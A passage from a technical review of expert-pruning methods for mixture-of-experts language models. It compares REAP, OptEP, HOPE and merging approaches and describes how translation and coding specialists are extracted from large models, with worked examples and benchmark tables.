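The two are equivalent only if the mask acts before the layer picks its top experts. Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, multiply a deleted expert's router score by zero at that point. Their scores are never negative, so zero puts the expert last. Multiplying by zero would fail on the raw scores in the example, because expert 1's score would change from 2 to 0 and still be higher than expert 4's score of −1, so a raw score has to be set to minus infinity instead.

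Setting an expert's output to zero after the router has chosen it is different from deleting the expert. Expert 1 would still take one of the two places and 0.73 of the weight, so no other expert would replace it. The layer would output (0, 0.54), whereas deletion gives (0.54, 1.46).

Where the mask is applied also matters in models that apply the softmax to all the experts and don't rescale the chosen weights. With the same four scores, experts 2 and 3 have weights of 0.24 and 0.09 there. Deleting expert 1 and its router row raises them to 0.67 and 0.24, because the softmax covers only three experts. Masking expert 1 after the softmax leaves them at 0.24 and 0.09, so the routed output is about a third as large as it is after deletion.

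### Redundant and cooperating experts

When experts are redundant, deleting them one at a time or scoring them by output size can give misleading results. For example, suppose a layer runs one expert per token, with a gating weight of 1. The router sends three equally common kinds of token to experts A, B and C respectively. A and B always output (4, 0), while C always outputs (0, 3). If either A or B is missing, its tokens go to the other.

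Deleting either A or B alone causes no error. Deleting both sends their tokens to C, which outputs (0, 3) where the layer should output (4, 0), an error of length 5. Deleting C causes an error of the same length on C's tokens. Someone who tested each expert by deleting it alone would therefore rate C as essential and A and B as worthless. If they could keep only one expert, they would keep C and damage two thirds of the tokens, whereas keeping A would damage one third.

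REAP makes the opposite mistake. It scores A and B at 4 and C at 3, so with room for two experts it keeps A and B and loses C's function. Keeping C and either A or B would have lost nothing.

Cooperating experts cause a different problem, because keeping one may help little without the other. Suppose that a layer runs two experts with equal weights and normally picks D and E for some token. D outputs (3, 4) and E outputs (3, −4), so the second components cancel and the layer outputs (3, 0). The available replacements output (0, 0). If both D and E are removed, the error is 3. Keeping only D gives (1.5, 2), which lowers the error to 2.5, while keeping both lowers it to zero. REAP scores each expert separately and gives D and E 2.5 each, so the scores don't reflect the benefit of keeping both. If a third expert scores 2.6 on other tokens and there is room for two, REAP keeps that expert and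 only one of the pair.

### Searching through the possible sets

The direct solution is to measure the damage from deleting each possible set. For each layer, Lu and colleagues stored the inputs and outputs of the full layer on the calibration text, then looked for the set C of r experts that came closest to reproducing the outputs:

$$\min_{|C| = r}\ \lVert F'(x, C) - F(x)\rVert_F$$

F(x) holds the full layer's outputs for all calibration tokens, and F′(x, C) holds the pruned layer's. The norm is the square root of the sum of squared differences. Because the search runs the pruned layer with its actual routing, it accounts for replacement, renormalisation, redundancy and cooperation within the layer.

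In each layer of Mixtral 8x7B, there are 28 ways to keep six of the eight experts and 70 ways to keep four. The search took about 30 minutes when keeping six and 90 minutes when keeping four. With four experts kept per layer and general web text used for calibration, the pruned model averaged 59.57 on eight general tests, compared with 56.41 for random deletion and 55.83 for deletion by frequency.

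Newer models have far too many possible sets of experts to try them all. There are about 600 million ways to keep 16 of 32 experts, and about 2.4 × 10³⁷ ways to keep 64 of 128. Lu and colleagues warned that their search would become cumbersome at 32 experts per layer.

Their search also treats each layer separately, feeding it inputs from the full model even though earlier layers will have lost experts too. They tried pruning the layers in order, so that each search took the earlier deletions into account. The average rose slightly at 75% retention, from 64.22 to 64.48, but fell at 50%, from 59.57 to 57.53. They suspect the sequential version overfitted the small calibration sample.

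### OptEP: making the choice continuous

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues replace the search with an optimisation that they call OptEP. Each expert gets a selection variable $z_i$ between 0 and 1 in place of a yes-or-no decision:

$$\min_{z}\ \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{T_m}\sum_{t=1}^{T_m}\lVert y_t - \tilde y_t(z)\rVert^{\alpha}, \qquad \tilde y_t(z) = \frac{\sum_i z_i\,a_{i,t}\,e_{i,t}}{\sum_i z_i\,a_{i,t}}$$

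M is the number of calibration examples and $T_m$ is the number of tokens in example m. Dividing by $T_m$ stops long solutions from dominating. The vector $y_t$ is the full layer's routed output for token t, $a_{i,t}$ is the router score of expert i, and α is 1 or 2. The approximate output $\tilde y_t$ mixes all the experts rather than the top few, because a top-k choice changes abruptly and has no useful gradient. After the optimisation, the method keeps the s experts with the largest $z_i$ in each layer and restores normal top-k routing.

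The gradient shows how this handles redundancy. For α = 2, the benefit of increasing $z_i$ slightly is proportional to

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{T_m}\sum_{t=1}^{T_m} \frac{a_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_j a_{j,t}}\,\big\langle\, y_t - \tilde y_t,\ e_{i,t} - \tilde y_t \,\big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. The left-hand vector is what the current mixture lacks, and the right-hand vector is the direction in which expert i would move it. In the example with A, B and C, if only C is selected, both vectors are (4, −3) on B's tokens, so B's score, the inner product, is 25. If only A is selected, B adds nothing on any token and its score is zero. A fixed ranking amounts to computing these scores once and never updating them.

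The method applies the limit on the number of experts only when it picks the largest $z_i$, so the continuous problem doesn't force a choice between two duplicate experts. This seems to do little harm on Mixtral, where an exact search for the same objective is feasible and the method's results stayed within 3 points of that search's results.

The paper's main version is weighted to give more importance to tokens that use rarely chosen experts. Each token's weight is the sum of $1/n_i$ over the experts that run on it, where $n_i$ is the number of calibration tokens that expert $i$ receives. An optional step then trains the kept experts to reproduce the original layer's outputs, with a penalty for moving far from their original parameters. This step goes through the layers in order, so experts in later layers can adjust to changes in earlier ones.

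For the Qwen and GLM models, the calibration sets contained 524,288 tokens of correct solutions generated by the full model. The table compares REAP with the weighted version of OptEP at the lightest and heaviest pruning tested. MATH-500 is a set of competition-style mathematics problems. All three models have 128 routed experts per layer.

| Model and test | Retention | REAP | OptEP | OptEP with weight update | Full model |
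|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MATH-500 | 50% | 94.73 | 95.47 | 96.13 | 96.40 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MATH-500 | 25% | 76.07 | 83.47 | 87.40 | 96.40 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, LiveCodeBench | 75% | 59.83 | 61.44 | 61.19 | 60.57 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, LiveCodeBench | 37.5% | 38.43 | 48.88 | 53.48 | 60.57 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, MATH-500 | 50% | 96.07 | 96.13 | 96.47 | 97.60 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, MATH-500 | 25% | 84.07 | 91.87 | 94.67 | 97.60 |
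| Qwen3-235B-A22B, LiveCodeBench | 75% | 64.68 | 64.18 | 66.42 | 66.67 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, LiveCodeBench | 37.5% | 41.17 | 51.99 | 56.22 | 66.67 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, MATH-500 | 50% | 96.60 | 96.20 | 97.00 | 97.87 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, MATH-500 | 25% | 75.87 | 80.47 | 86.93 | 97.87 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, LiveCodeBench | 75% | 64.18 | 64.30 | 62.06 | 65.30 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, LiveCodeBench | 50% | 49.88 | 52.61 | 56.22 | 65.30 |

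With light pruning, choosing experts jointly makes almost no difference, because any sensible score keeps enough of them. Under heavy pruning, the advantage grows, reaching 10 points on code. It can't all be attributed to interactions between experts, because OptEP and REAP also measure damage differently. OptEP compares whole output vectors, while REAP uses only their lengths.

On Mixtral at 50% retention, OptEP scored 12.89 on GSM8K and Lu and colleagues' search scored 11.96, compared with 47.61 for the full model. The weight update raised OptEP's score to 28.16, but like any training after pruning, it weakens the evidence about the original experts. The comparison with the older search also depends on the set-up. At 75% retention, the search kept 52% of the full model's GSM8K score in these tests but 87% in Lu and colleagues' own tests, which used different calibration problems.

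### HOPE: counting pairs

The method of Tseng and colleagues, HOPE, keeps the speed of scoring but adds a term for each pair of experts. During one pass over the calibration text, it fills a table for each layer:

$$F_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t:\ i,\,j\text{ both run}} g_{i,t}\,g_{j,t}\,\lVert e_{i,t}\rVert\,\lVert e_{j,t}\rVert$$

It then picks the set to delete by minimising

$$p^{\top} F\, p = \sum_{i} p_i F_{ii} + 2\sum_{i<j} p_i\, p_j F_{ij}$$

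where $p_i$ is 1 for a deleted expert and 0 for a kept one, and the number of deletions is fixed. The first sum charges for each deletion separately. The second adds a charge when two deleted experts used to run on the same tokens with large outputs. A standard solver takes one or two seconds per layer, and calibration takes 6–7% longer than for REAP.

Tseng and colleagues prove that the squared substitution error is at most $(1+\rho)^2$ times the squared total contribution of the deleted experts, where $\rho$ is the ratio of the largest output norm in the layer to the smallest. Averaged over the calibration tokens, this squared contribution is $p^{\top}Fp$. The bound is loose, since the factor is 121 when $\rho$ is ten. In practice, they divide each entry of $F$ by the number of tokens on which both experts run, instead of by $T$. This gives full weight to pairs that rarely run together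 but interact strongly, though the method no longer minimises the quantity in the proof.

Without its pair terms, HOPE is nearly the same as REAP. HOPE's diagonal entries average the square of an expert's contribution, while REAP averages the contribution itself. For an expert that contributes 1 on one token and 3 on another, the diagonal entry is 5, while the REAP score is 2, or 4 when squared. In the researchers' tests, HOPE without pair terms deleted the same experts as REAP, so the researchers attribute any improvement over REAP to the pair terms.

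HOPE handles cooperation better than redundancy. In the D and E example, the penalty is 6.25 for deleting one expert and 25 for deleting both, so HOPE tends to avoid deleting two experts that run on the same token. However, F contains only lengths, so the penalty would be the same if the outputs of D and E pointed in the same direction. With A, B and C, no two experts run together, so the pair terms are all zero and HOPE wrongly deletes C, as REAP does.

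Tseng and colleagues tested five methods on GLM-4.5-Air and two newer Qwen models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which have 256 experts per layer. HOPE's average rank was 2.07 across 54 combinations of model, calibration text, retention and benchmark. Under the heaviest pruning it was 1.58, against 2.42 for REAP, the next best. HOPE's clearest gains were on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, where it beat REAP in every test under heavy pruning, by 2.8 points on average and 6.1 at most.

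The ranks don't show how much the methods differ on individual tests. With half of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's experts kept and code as calibration text, HOPE and REAP have nearly equal averages over eight benchmarks, 42.93 and 43.00, but they keep different abilities. HOPE scores 48.01 on LiveCodeBench to REAP's 28.49, but 29.77 on MMLU to REAP's 50.15. Some of the benchmark scores are also hard to trust. The full model gets 0.35% on PopQA, a test of factual recall, and the half-size HOPE model gets 10.21%, which probably reflects the format of the answers more than knowledge.

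HOPE and OptEP appeared within about a month of each other, and neither paper compares the two methods. Both find that joint selection helps most under heavy pruning, where the choice of experts can make the most difference.

### Pruning against merging

Averaging two similar experts into one might preserve more than deleting either. Lasby and colleagues argue that merging has its own drawback, because the router can no longer control the two experts separately.

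Suppose that experts i and j both run on a token, and let $r = g_i/(g_i+g_j)$ be the share of their combined weight that goes to expert i. Together they contribute

$$(g_i+g_j)\,\big(r\,e_i + (1-r)\,e_j\big)$$

The router can change r from token to token. After merging, one expert receives the combined weight. If its output is a fixed blend, $\alpha e_i + (1-\alpha) e_j$, the average squared error is

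$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g_i+g_j)^2\,(r-\alpha)^2\,\lVert e_i - e_j\rVert^2\big]$$

If the three factors are roughly unrelated across tokens, the best α is the average of r, and the remaining error is proportional to the variance of r. The merge has no error only if the router always mixes the two experts in the same proportion or their outputs are identical. The fixed blend is a simplification, because real methods average the experts' weights, and averaging the weights of nonlinear networks does not necessarily average their outputs.

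Suppose experts i and j output (4, 0) and (0, 3), their combined weight is 0.5, and expert i's share of that weight, r, is 0.9 on one token and 0.1 on another. The best blend gives an error of 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 = 1 on both tokens. Deleting expert j instead gives errors of 0.15 and 1.35, ignoring its replacement and the renormalisation. The mean squared errors are close, at 1 for merging and 0.92 for pruning. Lasby and colleagues accept that neither method is better in every case. They expect pruning to do better in models with many experts, where each expert has a small weight and the router varies the mixture widely. Pruning also affects only the tokens that used the deleted expert, whereas merging affects tokens that used either expert.

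They compared REAP with two merging methods. M-SMoE groups experts with similar router scores around the most frequently used ones, and HC-SMoE groups experts with similar average outputs. The results at 50% retention, in per cent, were as follows.

| Model | Method | Code | Mathematics | Creative writing | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Full model | 58.1 | 88.7 | 81.1 | 72.1 |
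| Qwen3-30B-A3B | REAP | 55.7 | 87.5 | 71.8 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | M-SMoE | 41.3 | 83.1 | 72.5 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | HC-SMoE | 37.9 | 72.8 | 0.8 | 54.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Full model | 59.7 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 74.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | REAP | 55.3 | 87.3 | 75.4 | 55.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | M-SMoE | 29.6 | 46.5 | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | HC-SMoE | 44.1 | 70.0 | 59.3 | 56.4 |

Merging does much worse than pruning on code and mathematics, where the model has to write out an answer, but the merging method HC-SMoE is slightly ahead on multiple choice. A multiple-choice score comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the given answers, so the model generates no text in which errors could build up. In longer responses, the merged models' predictions drifted from the full model's faster than the pruned model's did. Earlier work that favoured merging had relied on multiple-choice tests and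 how well models predict text.

There is still a decent case for grouping similar experts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Diversifying the Expert Knowledge for Task-Agnostic Pruning in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, bypassed Mixtral's router and gave every expert in a layer the same inputs. In the first layer, experts 2 to 5 had similarity scores above 0.7. Their method groups similar experts, then averages the expert weights and router rows within each group. The merged expert gets its own router score, so the algebra for summed gating weights does not apply exactly. They report better results than earlier pruning methods on general language tasks for Mixtral, DeepSeek and Qwen models.

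Their similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, can overstate redundancy because it compares how each expert arranges the inputs relative to one another and ignores rotation. If one expert's output were always another's rotated by 90 degrees, the two would score as identical, but neither could replace the other.

Experts can also be grouped without being averaged. One option Zhang and colleagues considered was to keep only the most frequently used expert in each group, which removes duplicates and leaves the remaining experts unchanged. HC-SMoE's better results may also come partly from leaving experts unchanged. Lasby and colleagues found that it leaves many experts in groups of one and puts most of the others into a few very large groups. When they capped the group size at 32, its results on code fell sharply.

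Merging may also work better than deletion for models with few experts. In Markovic-Voronov and colleagues' tests on Mixtral at 75% retention, the merging method M-SMoE scored 30.51 on GSM8K, while the best method that only deleted experts scored 25.32. The order reversed on the programming test MBPP, where M-SMoE scored 38.05 and OptEP scored 47.61.

### How many experts to keep in each layer

Most of these methods use a uniform budget, which keeps the same number of experts in every layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts, so a uniform budget at 50% retention keeps 64 in each. With a global budget, the method ranks all 6,144 experts in one list and keeps the best 3,072, whichever layers they are in. With a layer-specific budget, the method first sets how many experts to keep in each layer, for instance by searching over possible allocations, and then chooses which ones to keep.

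Keeping the same number of experts in every layer is simple, and standard software can load the pruned model after a change to one setting. But it wastes capacity if some layers need more experts than others. Ranking experts across the whole model can leave more of them in the layers that need them, but only if scores from different layers are comparable. If later layers produce larger outputs, a ranking by output norm will favour their experts whether or not those experts matter more. Any non-uniform method also has to leave each layer at least as many experts as that layer runs per token.

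The evidence doesn't settle how best to divide the pruning budget among layers. Lasby and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Muzio and colleagues in which global pruning by gating weight beat uniform pruning by frequency, but that comparison changed both the budget and the score used to rank experts. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues ran four tests on Mixtral, and in all of them DiEP, which lets the number of experts vary by layer, did worse than OptEP, which uses a uniform budget. At 50% retention, DiEP scored 16.54 on MBPP and OptEP scored 30.31. Mixtral has only eight experts per layer, though, which leaves little room to vary the budget. Tseng and colleagues outline an extension of HOPE that works across layers, but warn that it may prune some layers too heavily without extra constraints.

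### What one expert's importance means

If experts work jointly, the importance of any one expert depends on which others remain. When experts A and B can substitute for each other, deleting B has no effect while A is present but a large effect once A is gone. If a study deletes expert 17 alone and sees no effect, the result shows that the rest of the layer can function without that expert, but the expert may still do the work when it is present.

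Joint selection still depends on the calibration text. When Tseng and colleagues switched between code problems and software-engineering transcripts, the two sets of experts that HOPE deleted had an overlap of 0.60 (the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one), and REAP's had an overlap of 0.61. Repeated samples of the same kind of text gave overlaps above 0.95.

Some methods average an expert's contribution over many sampled sets of other experts. This gives a fairer ranking but can hide interactions between experts. Deleting D from the full layer raises the error by 2.5, while restoring D to a layer that lacks both D and E lowers it by only 0.5. The average, 1.5, is wrong in both situations. To claim that expert 17 holds part of a capability, researchers need to say which other experts were present when they tested it, and ideally test it with several sets.

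## Specialists cut from trained models: translation and code

A whole set of experts is easier to test than a single expert, whose importance depends on which others remain. To test a set, researchers delete every expert outside it and check whether the model still does the task. The first such tests used small language-understanding models and a dedicated translation model. In later tests, researchers cut translation and coding models out of general-purpose language models.

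### Early specialists

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Specific Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, cut a model down to one expert per layer. The model was trained to fill in missing words rather than to write text. Two of its layers had 32 experts each, with one running per token. They deleted experts while fine-tuning the model on a task, dividing the fine-tuning into 32 equal windows and adding up the gating weight each expert received in each window. An expert stayed if its share of the total was at least β/Z, where Z is the number of experts still in the layer and β sets the pace of deletion. With β at 0.5 and ten experts left, the threshold is 5%. Halfway through fine-tuning, they kept only the top expert in each layer and spent the remaining half adapting it to the task.

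On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the full model averaged 86.80 after ordinary fine-tuning and the single-expert model averaged 86.16. A dense model of the same shape, which never had extra experts, averaged 85.32. The benefit of having experts is the full model's 1.48-point lead over the dense model, and the single-expert model kept 0.84 points of it, or 57%. On SQuAD 2.0, a test of answering questions about a passage, it kept 0.63 of a 0.82-point lead. The paper's claim that one expert preserves 99.3% of the benefits matches the ratio of the total GLUE scores, 86.16 to 86.80, rather than the share of the lead that was kept.

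It is hard to tell how much of this the surviving expert learned before fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues deleted one expert per window, which left the last expert little time to train alone, the average fell to 84.63, below the dense model. They think that time was too short. The GLUE comparison also lacks a randomly chosen expert given the same training, which might have done nearly as well.

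Koishekenov, Berard and Nikoulina (2022), in *Memory-efficient NLLB-200*, avoided this problem by pruning without further training. NLLB-200 is a translation model for 202 languages with 54.5 billion parameters. Its encoder processes the source sentence, and its decoder writes the translation. Each has six MoE layers with 128 experts per layer, two of which run per token. Koishekenov and colleagues ranked the experts by how often the router placed them first and by their gating weights when it did. They chose encoder experts separately for each source language and decoder experts for each target language.

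They kept 36 experts in each encoder layer and 12 in each decoder layer, for a total of 288 of 1,536, or about 19%. The pruned model needed one 32 GB GPU instead of at least four. They then tested all 40,602 translation directions with chrF++, which measures how many short sequences of characters and words a translation has in common with a reference. The average score fell only from 35.74 to 35.46. A dense model from the same family, with 3.3 billion parameters, scored 34.64.

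There is good evidence that choosing experts by language helped. In a test on 53 languages, keeping the same 288 experts for every language scored 35.34, while choosing them by language scored 36.61. The full model scored 36.81, and the smaller dense model scored 35.81, which was also better than the common set. At 50% retention, though, using a common set did not lower the score.

Koishekenov and colleagues found that the decoder experts chosen at 25% retention depended largely on the target language. Sets chosen for the same target language had overlaps of 0.55 to 0.87, whatever the source language (1 would mean identical sets), compared with 0.13 to 0.39 for different target languages. Two random selections of a quarter of the experts in each layer would have an overlap of about 0.14, so the overlap for some pairs of languages was close to chance. Related languages such as Portuguese,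 Asturian and French tended to use similar decoder experts.

### A translator inside a general model

NLLB-200 only translates, so its experts have little else to specialise in. A general language model also writes code, does mathematics and answers questions, so translation may need only a small part of the model. Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) tested this on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*.

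Each model translated passages from the development part of FLoRes, a set of sentences translated into about 200 languages, and the experts in each layer were ranked by routing mass. The calibration languages were German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic, each paired with English.

They also let the number of kept experts vary by layer. Earlier work by Bandarkar and others had found that language-specific processing is concentrated in the first and last few layers, so Martin and colleagues kept more experts there. To decide how many, they compared each layer's routing mass on text in the target language with its routing mass on English. The measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no experts in common. Each layer first gets the minimum number of experts, and the divergences determine how to divide the rest:

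$$c_\ell = k + \frac{d_\ell}{\sum_m d_m}\,(C - Lk)$$

Here $c_\ell$ is the number of experts kept in layer ℓ, $d_\ell$ is that layer's divergence, k is the number of experts that run per token, L is the number of MoE layers, and C is the total number of experts to keep. The method then rounds the results and passes on any surplus from layers that are already full.

GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers of 32 experts and runs four per token. At 25% retention, C is 192 experts. The minimum of four per layer uses 96 of these, and the other 96 are divided among the layers in proportion to their divergence. A layer with 10% of the total divergence gets 9.6 more, for a total of 13 or 14, while a layer with 1% ends up with about five. At 12.5% retention, the minimum uses all 96 experts, so every layer keeps exactly four. All four run on every token, and the router only sets their weights.

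The main results use xCOMET, a trained model that rates translations from 0 to 1. An output with no usable translation counts as 0. The first three score columns cover FLoRes, and the last is the average on WMT24++, a second translation benchmark. "Distilled" means the researchers trained the pruned model on 10,000 translations by the full model.

| Model | Retention | Parameters | From English | Into English | FLoRes average | WMT24++ average |
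|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 20.9 billion | 0.926 | 0.958 | 0.942 | 0.830 |
| Pruned | 50% | 11.3 billion | 0.909 | 0.951 | 0.930 | 0.812 |
| Pruned | 37.5% | 9.0 billion | 0.863 | 0.929 | 0.896 | 0.771 |
| Pruned | 31% | 7.8 billion | 0.819 | 0.899 | 0.859 | 0.734 |
| Pruned, distilled | 31% | 7.8 billion | 0.874 | 0.934 | 0.904 | 0.786 |
| Pruned, distilled | 25% | 6.6 billion | 0.869 | 0.936 | 0.902 | 0.789 |
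| Pruned, distilled | 19% | 5.4 billion | 0.847 | 0.932 | 0.890 | 0.772 |
| Pruned, distilled | 12.5% | 4.2 billion | 0.812 | 0.930 | 0.871 | 0.747 |
| NLLB-200, dense | – | 3.3 billion | 0.882 | 0.954 | 0.918 | 0.784 |
| TranslateGemma-4B | – | 4.3 billion | 0.933 | 0.958 | 0.945 | 0.852 |

Half of the experts are evidently enough to keep nearly all of the model's translation ability, at least in German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Mandarin, the languages the averages cover. The averages leave out Bengali and Egyptian Arabic, where the model is weaker even before pruning and recovers less well after heavy pruning.

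Pruning doesn't yet work as well as training a small translation model. TranslateGemma-4B, which Google trained for translation, is about the size of the smallest pruned model and scores 0.074 higher on FLoRes and 0.105 higher on WMT24++. But the pruned models needed very little extra training, and pruning cut GPU memory use from 41.7 GiB for the full model to 15.0 GiB at 25% retention and 10.5 GiB at 12.5%.

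### Which score found the translation experts

Martin and colleagues compared their method with three other ways of choosing experts. These tests used the four calibration languages and a smaller sample, on which the full GPT-OSS-20B scores 0.883. Koishekenov and colleagues introduced the "NLLB-200 score".

| Method | Experts per layer | 50% retention | 31% retention | 25% retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
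| Routing mass | Varies | 0.864 | 0.753 | 0.537 |
| Routing mass | Uniform | 0.845 | 0.706 | 0.494 |
| NLLB-200 score | Uniform | 0.850 | 0.721 | 0.521 |
| REAP | Uniform | 0.801 | 0.347 | 0.107 |
| Random | Uniform | 0.377 | 0.013 | 0.008 |

Routing mass by itself is no better than the older NLLB-200 score. The full method beats that score because it keeps different numbers of experts in different layers. This was clearest in German, where the benefit was mostly that the model could be pruned more heavily before it produced broken output, not that it translated better at every level of pruning.

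REAP does much worse here, although it also takes output size into account. Martin and colleagues suggest that translation relies on "workhorse" experts, which contribute a little to many tokens and may keep the output stable and well formed. REAP does not score experts higher for being used often. The researchers also suggest that the normalisation between layers reduces the effect of large outputs.

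Both explanations are plausible, but neither can apply to every model. On Qwen3-30B-A3B at 50% retention, their full method scored 0.844, compared with 0.804 for the NLLB-200 score and 0.801 for REAP. At lower retention, both alternatives did better than the full method, but every method had lost a lot of quality by then. On DeepSeek-R1, Dong and colleagues got much better results when they added output size to the gating weight. An expert's usefulness for translation may depend on how often it runs in one model and on how large its outputs are in another.

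When the researchers reversed their ranking and deleted the experts with the highest routing mass first, the model did worse than with random deletion. Giving the fewest experts to the layers with the highest divergence also did worse than a uniform budget, and combining the two reversals made the model collapse earliest. So both the ranking and the budget contain information about what the model needs to translate. The reversed ranking doesn't show that the deleted experts are specific to translation, because deleting the most heavily used experts could damage any task.

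### Other languages and other kinds of text

To test whether experts chosen on four languages also work for others, Martin and colleagues evaluated GPT-OSS-20B on Russian, Spanish and Mandarin, which they had not used for calibration. As they deleted more experts, scores in these languages stayed level and then fell at about the same points as in the calibration languages. Calibrating on one of the four languages also worked fairly well for the other three.

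Translation direction mattered little as well. Experts chosen while the model translated out of English worked about as well for translating into English as experts chosen for that direction, and sometimes better. The researchers think writing in another language is harder than understanding it and more easily damaged. If so, a set of experts that can write German would usually be good enough to read it.

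The specialists also handled other kinds of text, including European Union legal documents for German, texts about Kyoto for Japanese, technical writing for Bengali, and song lyrics, novels and subtitles for Egyptian Arabic. As retention decreased, scores fell in much the same way as on FLoRes, though the absolute scores differed. This suggests that the experts the method found were not only useful for encyclopedia-style sentences.

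The experts kept for different languages were largely the same. At 25% retention, the average overlap between two languages' sets was 0.74, compared with 0.16 for random sets with the same number of experts in each layer. The overlap of all four sets was 0.58, compared with 0.01 by chance. The paper's discussion gives the overlap between languages as around 0.6, which is closer to the four-language figure than to the pairwise one.

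These overlaps are far higher than those between target languages in NLLB-200's decoder. GPT-OSS-20B may use the same experts to write German and Bengali, but the calibration text probably explains part of the difference. Martin and colleagues averaged routing mass over the instruction, the English passage and the translation. The English passages were identical for every target language, so experts that process English would rank highly in all four sets. NLLB-200 processes the source text in its encoder, where the chosen experts depended only on the source language. Scoring GPT-OSS-20B's experts on the translated words alone would show how much of the overlap remains.

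The success on unseen languages doesn't depend on how the overlap is explained. At least for widely used languages, the kept experts and the unpruned parts of the model can do most of the translating without any calibration text in the language. It is less clear whether this holds for a language with little training data. Russian, Spanish and Mandarin are well represented in training data, and Martin and colleagues suggest that the model may store knowledge specific to such languages in several places.

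### How heavily pruned models fail

Martin and colleagues found that, besides making more vocabulary and grammar mistakes, heavily pruned translation models often got stuck in reasoning loops, produced malformed output or never gave a final answer. With only 12.5% of its experts left and before any further training, GPT-OSS-20B failed in one of these last three ways on every input.

A model that writes text is vulnerable to this kind of failure because each token it produces becomes input for the next. A small error can lead to unusual text, which the pruned layers then handle even less well. GPT-OSS-20B also reasons before it translates, so it must switch from reasoning to answering in the right format. If it repeats itself until it reaches the 2,048-token limit, it scores 0 even if it could have translated the sentence.

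An average that includes such failures can make a model seem to have lost the ability to translate. Suppose that 80% of its outputs are usable and score 0.90 on average, while the rest fail completely and score 0. The overall average is 0.72, the same as for a model that always answers but translates much worse. In the heavily pruned models, the usable outputs often still scored well. This isn't conclusive evidence that those models could still translate, since the sentences a damaged model can still finish may be the easier ones.

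Pruned NLLB-200 models had the problem only rarely, and in a milder form. In the affected outputs, the model usually translated the sentence correctly and then kept writing. One Tigrinya source sentence, for example, was about a tomb discovered in 1922. The model gave a reasonable translation, then added that the tomb dated from the mid-19th century, then that it dated from the mid-20th century, and repeated the last claim.

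The choice of metric can hide such errors. When Koishekenov and colleagues repeated every sentence of the full model's French output, the score fell by 47% on spBLEU, which strongly penalises extra text, but by only 13% on chrF++. Pruning also lowered spBLEU more, by about 3% across all 202 languages (from 17.48 to 16.97), compared with less than 1% for chrF++. The researchers suggest that some experts may specialise in ending the sentence and that keeping these might solve the problem, but they did not test this.

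### What recovery tuning restores

Martin and colleagues tried two kinds of recovery tuning, both of which updated all the remaining parameters. In one, they trained separate models on human translations from the FLoRes development set. In the other, which they call distillation, the full model translated 10,000 English passages into five languages, and they trained a single pruned model to produce the same translations. Distillation used three passes over the data with 16 examples per update, which comes to fewer than 2,000 updates.

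At 31% retention, distillation raised the FLoRes average from 0.859 to 0.904, closing just over half of the gap to the full model. At 12.5%, a model that had failed on every input scored 0.871 after distillation. Which method works better depends on how many experts remain, although the paper calls distillation more effective overall. At 31% retention, averaging the published results for the same five languages gives 0.911 with human translations and 0.904 with distillation. At 12.5%, the averages are 0.833 and 0.871.

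The small amount of tuning needed suggests that it mainly restores stability. A few thousand examples per language seem far too few to teach a model to translate from scratch. The training examples were also all translations out of English, yet the biggest recovery was in translation into English. At 12.5% retention, the distilled model scored 0.930 in that direction, against 0.958 for the full model. Before tuning, the pruned model probably still had most of what it needed to understand the other languages but had lost the ability to produce a finished answer.

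Pruning also damaged translation quality, not just stability. Martin and colleagues distilled a model at 25% retention for Egyptian Arabic and Bengali. It failed on 0.05% of inputs, compared with 0.97% for the full model, but its translations were noticeably worse. Translation from English into Russian showed a similar loss. At 12.5% retention, the distilled model scored 0.747, 0.181 below the full model, while its score from Russian into English was only 0.013 below. These models can finish a translation, so they most likely lack knowledge of how to write well in those languages.

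The deleted experts may have held some of the ability to write Russian, and the training may have rebuilt part of it in the remaining experts. The study doesn't compare this model with one that lost the same number of experts at random and then trained on the same 10,000 examples. If the randomly pruned model recovered nearly as well, the original choice of experts would be weak evidence of where translation takes place. Without this comparison, the results from before training, mainly those at 50% retention, are better evidence about the original model.

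### Specialists for code and tool use

Martin and colleagues tested their specialists only on translation, so we don't know whether a model with half of GPT-OSS-20B's experts can still do other tasks, such as arithmetic or coding. Lasby and colleagues also tested the coding models on other tasks, so their results are more informative about what specialists lose.

REAP was used to prune two very large models without further training. Qwen3-Coder-480B has 160 experts per layer and was already a coding model. Kimi-K2, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters and 384 routed experts per layer. The calibration text included programming problems, examples of calling software tools, and records of models working through software-engineering tasks. The table gives scores in per cent.

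| Test | Qwen3-Coder-480B, full | Qwen3-Coder-480B, 50% retention | Kimi-K2, full | Kimi-K2, 50% retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short programming problems | 63.6 | 61.9 | 63.1 | 62.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54.0 | 52.2 | 55.4 | 57.6 |
| Tool use, overall | 69.0 | 67.4 | 66.6 | 56.4 |
| Tool use over several turns | 38.0 | 37.1 | 35.5 | 16.4 |
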